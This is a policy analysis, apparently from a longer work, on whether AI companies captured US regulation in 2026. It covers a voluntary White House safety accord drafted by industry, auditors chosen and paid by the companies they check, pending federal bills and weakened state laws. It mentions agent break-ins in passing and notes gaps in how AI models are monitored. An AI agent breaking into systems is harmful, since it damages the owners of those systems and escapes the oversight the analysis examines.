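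In June 2026 Trump issued an order on reviewing frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions". Less than four months later OpenAI signed the Accord, which no legislature had voted on.

### How the Accord came about

The Accord took about a week from idea to signature. Gold reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) that it began with a conversation between Zuckerberg and someone he met at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) identifies that person as Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and sent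 a draft to the other guests before the White House lunch. Five people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Zuckerberg was the chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

The Accord is one page long. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company promises four "layers":

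1. It monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

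Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But under the accord's text, each company polices only itself, and together they promise only to meet regularly to update their standards.

The industry's authorship of the accord is strong evidence that it acted and knew what it wanted, but much weaker evidence that it changed the result. On the morning of the lunch, before anyone signed, Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. Without Zuckerberg's draft, he might have asked the companies for nothing. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) add in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'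 AI development* that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

Competition with China gave Trump another reason to go easy on the companies. He described AI as a race with no second place and asked why he should cooperate much with Beijing when "we're leading". Public pressure pushed the other way. The meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI after a summer of break-ins by AI agents. The executives also agreed to help communities that objected to datacenters by supporting schools or lowering energy costs.

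Some people without a stake in the companies like this kind of arrangement. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step but said it left questions open. But Robin Jia, a computer scientist whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed, doubted that self-policing deserves so much faith.

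The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the Accord "a start", but Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks treated the job as done. Microsoft and Amazon sent senior people to the lunch but did not sign. Amodei had a further reason to sign whatever was offered, since the government had already punished his company for one refusal.

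The best evidence of capture may be Trump's remark to reporters afterwards that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. This is capture by expertise, in which the government leaves inspection to the companies because it doesn't think it can do the work itself. Yet the government's own AI testing centre, the successor to Kelly's institute, had already been evaluating frontier models for some time.

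### The auditors

Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, five days after the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC chairman would help to lead it. By mid-October the task force was telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

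On 3 December the White House published dates for the promises, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The White House gave no deadline for the auditors to finish.

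Unless the arrangement changes, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and there is good evidence that this matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

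American companies choose their financial auditors too, but financial auditors work to common standards, and a public body inspects them. AI auditors have no such standards or inspections. They will also be in place up to a month before the internal standards they are supposed to check. Each company will write its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets a standard that is too low.

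The Accord requires auditors to check whether controls work, but it doesn't entitle them to see any particular model or log, or to speak to any particular employee. A company could comply with its wording while giving auditors much less access than OpenAI gave its outside evaluators in 2026. The text names dangers such as hacking and biological weapons but not misuse by the company's own leaders, so an auditor hired to test for hacking might never ask who can give a model secret instructions.

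That leaves the board committee, which is only as independent as the people who appoint it. A trust appointed most of Anthropic's directors, but at SpaceX, the members of the committee that receives reports about Musk's AI models will depend on him for their seats.

The Accord sets no specific penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. General law might provide a way to enforce it, since the FTC can sue companies that deceive customers, and shareholders can sue over false statements. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force, so he is well placed to pursue an FTC case or decline to.

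Another vice chair is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. The industry drafted the agreement itself, but because it is voluntary and states no penalties, officials have a lot of freedom to decide who has failed to live up to it. A company that wanted predictable treatment might have done better with a statute.

### Three bills that would do more

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

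| | Who examines the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor that the company hires | Nothing new |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations under a new regulator | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations under a new regulator | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
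| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a model, and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Schiff's bill is close to what Altman asked for in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. If it requires approval only before release, it would do little about models that a company never releases. Evaluators working inside the company would be more likely to notice a private project, but only if they could see every model and not just the ones the company showed them. But they would report to the Commerce Department, which switched off two of Anthropic's models in June without publishing its evidence. A law with a standard of proof and a right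 of appeal would both grant and limit that kind of power.

The delay does not prove capture, because the bills are new, most bills fail, and Johnson told reporters that consensus on AI was "elusive". He also said the technology's progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI. Better evidence of capture would be a legislator dropping a bill after a lobbyist's visit, or telling colleagues that the Accord had made a law unnecessary.

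Dickinson would prefer no new regulator. He argues that agencies which depend on an industry's knowledge end up serving it, and that courts can apply existing rules on fraud and harm to AI. Judges are harder for one industry to capture than a specialised agency, but people normally sue after something has gone wrong, which is too late to stop a power grab. Ball proposes a compromise in which the government licenses several private bodies to certify AI companies, and companies that join get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Unlike the Accord's auditors, those bodies would answer to the government. Companies could still choose the most lenient body, a danger that Ball acknowledges and tries to guard against.

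### Where the industry lost

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Much of the industry wanted something like this ban, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The industry would not have lost by 98 votes if it had captured Congress, though the vote came before most of its election spending.

California, New York and Illinois then passed transparency laws for frontier AI companies. Trade groups and several large companies had fought the California and New York bills. Both laws survived, even though Trump ordered federal lawyers in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that he considered excessive.

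The laws are also weaker than the bills legislators first passed. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, and the law he signed a year later requires no such audits. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

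These changes come closer than the Accord to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because they can be compared with stricter texts and companies had openly asked for them. If this was capture, it was weak capture, since the public still gained two useful laws. The governors had other reasons too. Newsom said that SB 1047 would give a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, and some academics and Democratic members of Congress had also opposed it. Matching rules in two large states also spare companies from writing every report twice.

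Disagreements among the companies protected the public to some extent. Anthropic endorsed California's second bill while others lobbied to block or change it, so legislators heard from experts inside the industry who contradicted the rest. Regulators who depend on companies for knowledge are safer from capture when those companies disagree, but this protection would disappear if one company pulled far ahead or bought its rivals.

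### Record of the case

| | Election spending | White House Accord | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was done or hidden | Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025 to oppose strict AI laws; Anthropic gave $20 million to the other side | Zuckerberg drafted the agreement that governs his own company | Companies lobbied to block or weaken bills in California and New York |
| Delay to exposure | None for the main backers, who announced themselves; months for exact sums | One day after the signing | Little for the public campaigns; private lobbying is harder to date |
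| Who revealed it | The donors and election filings | Semafor, then Politico | The companies' own letters, disclosure filings and reporters |
| What followed | Mixed results in the early primaries | Deadlines for auditors and internal standards, but no penalties | Both states passed weaker laws than their legislatures had first approved |
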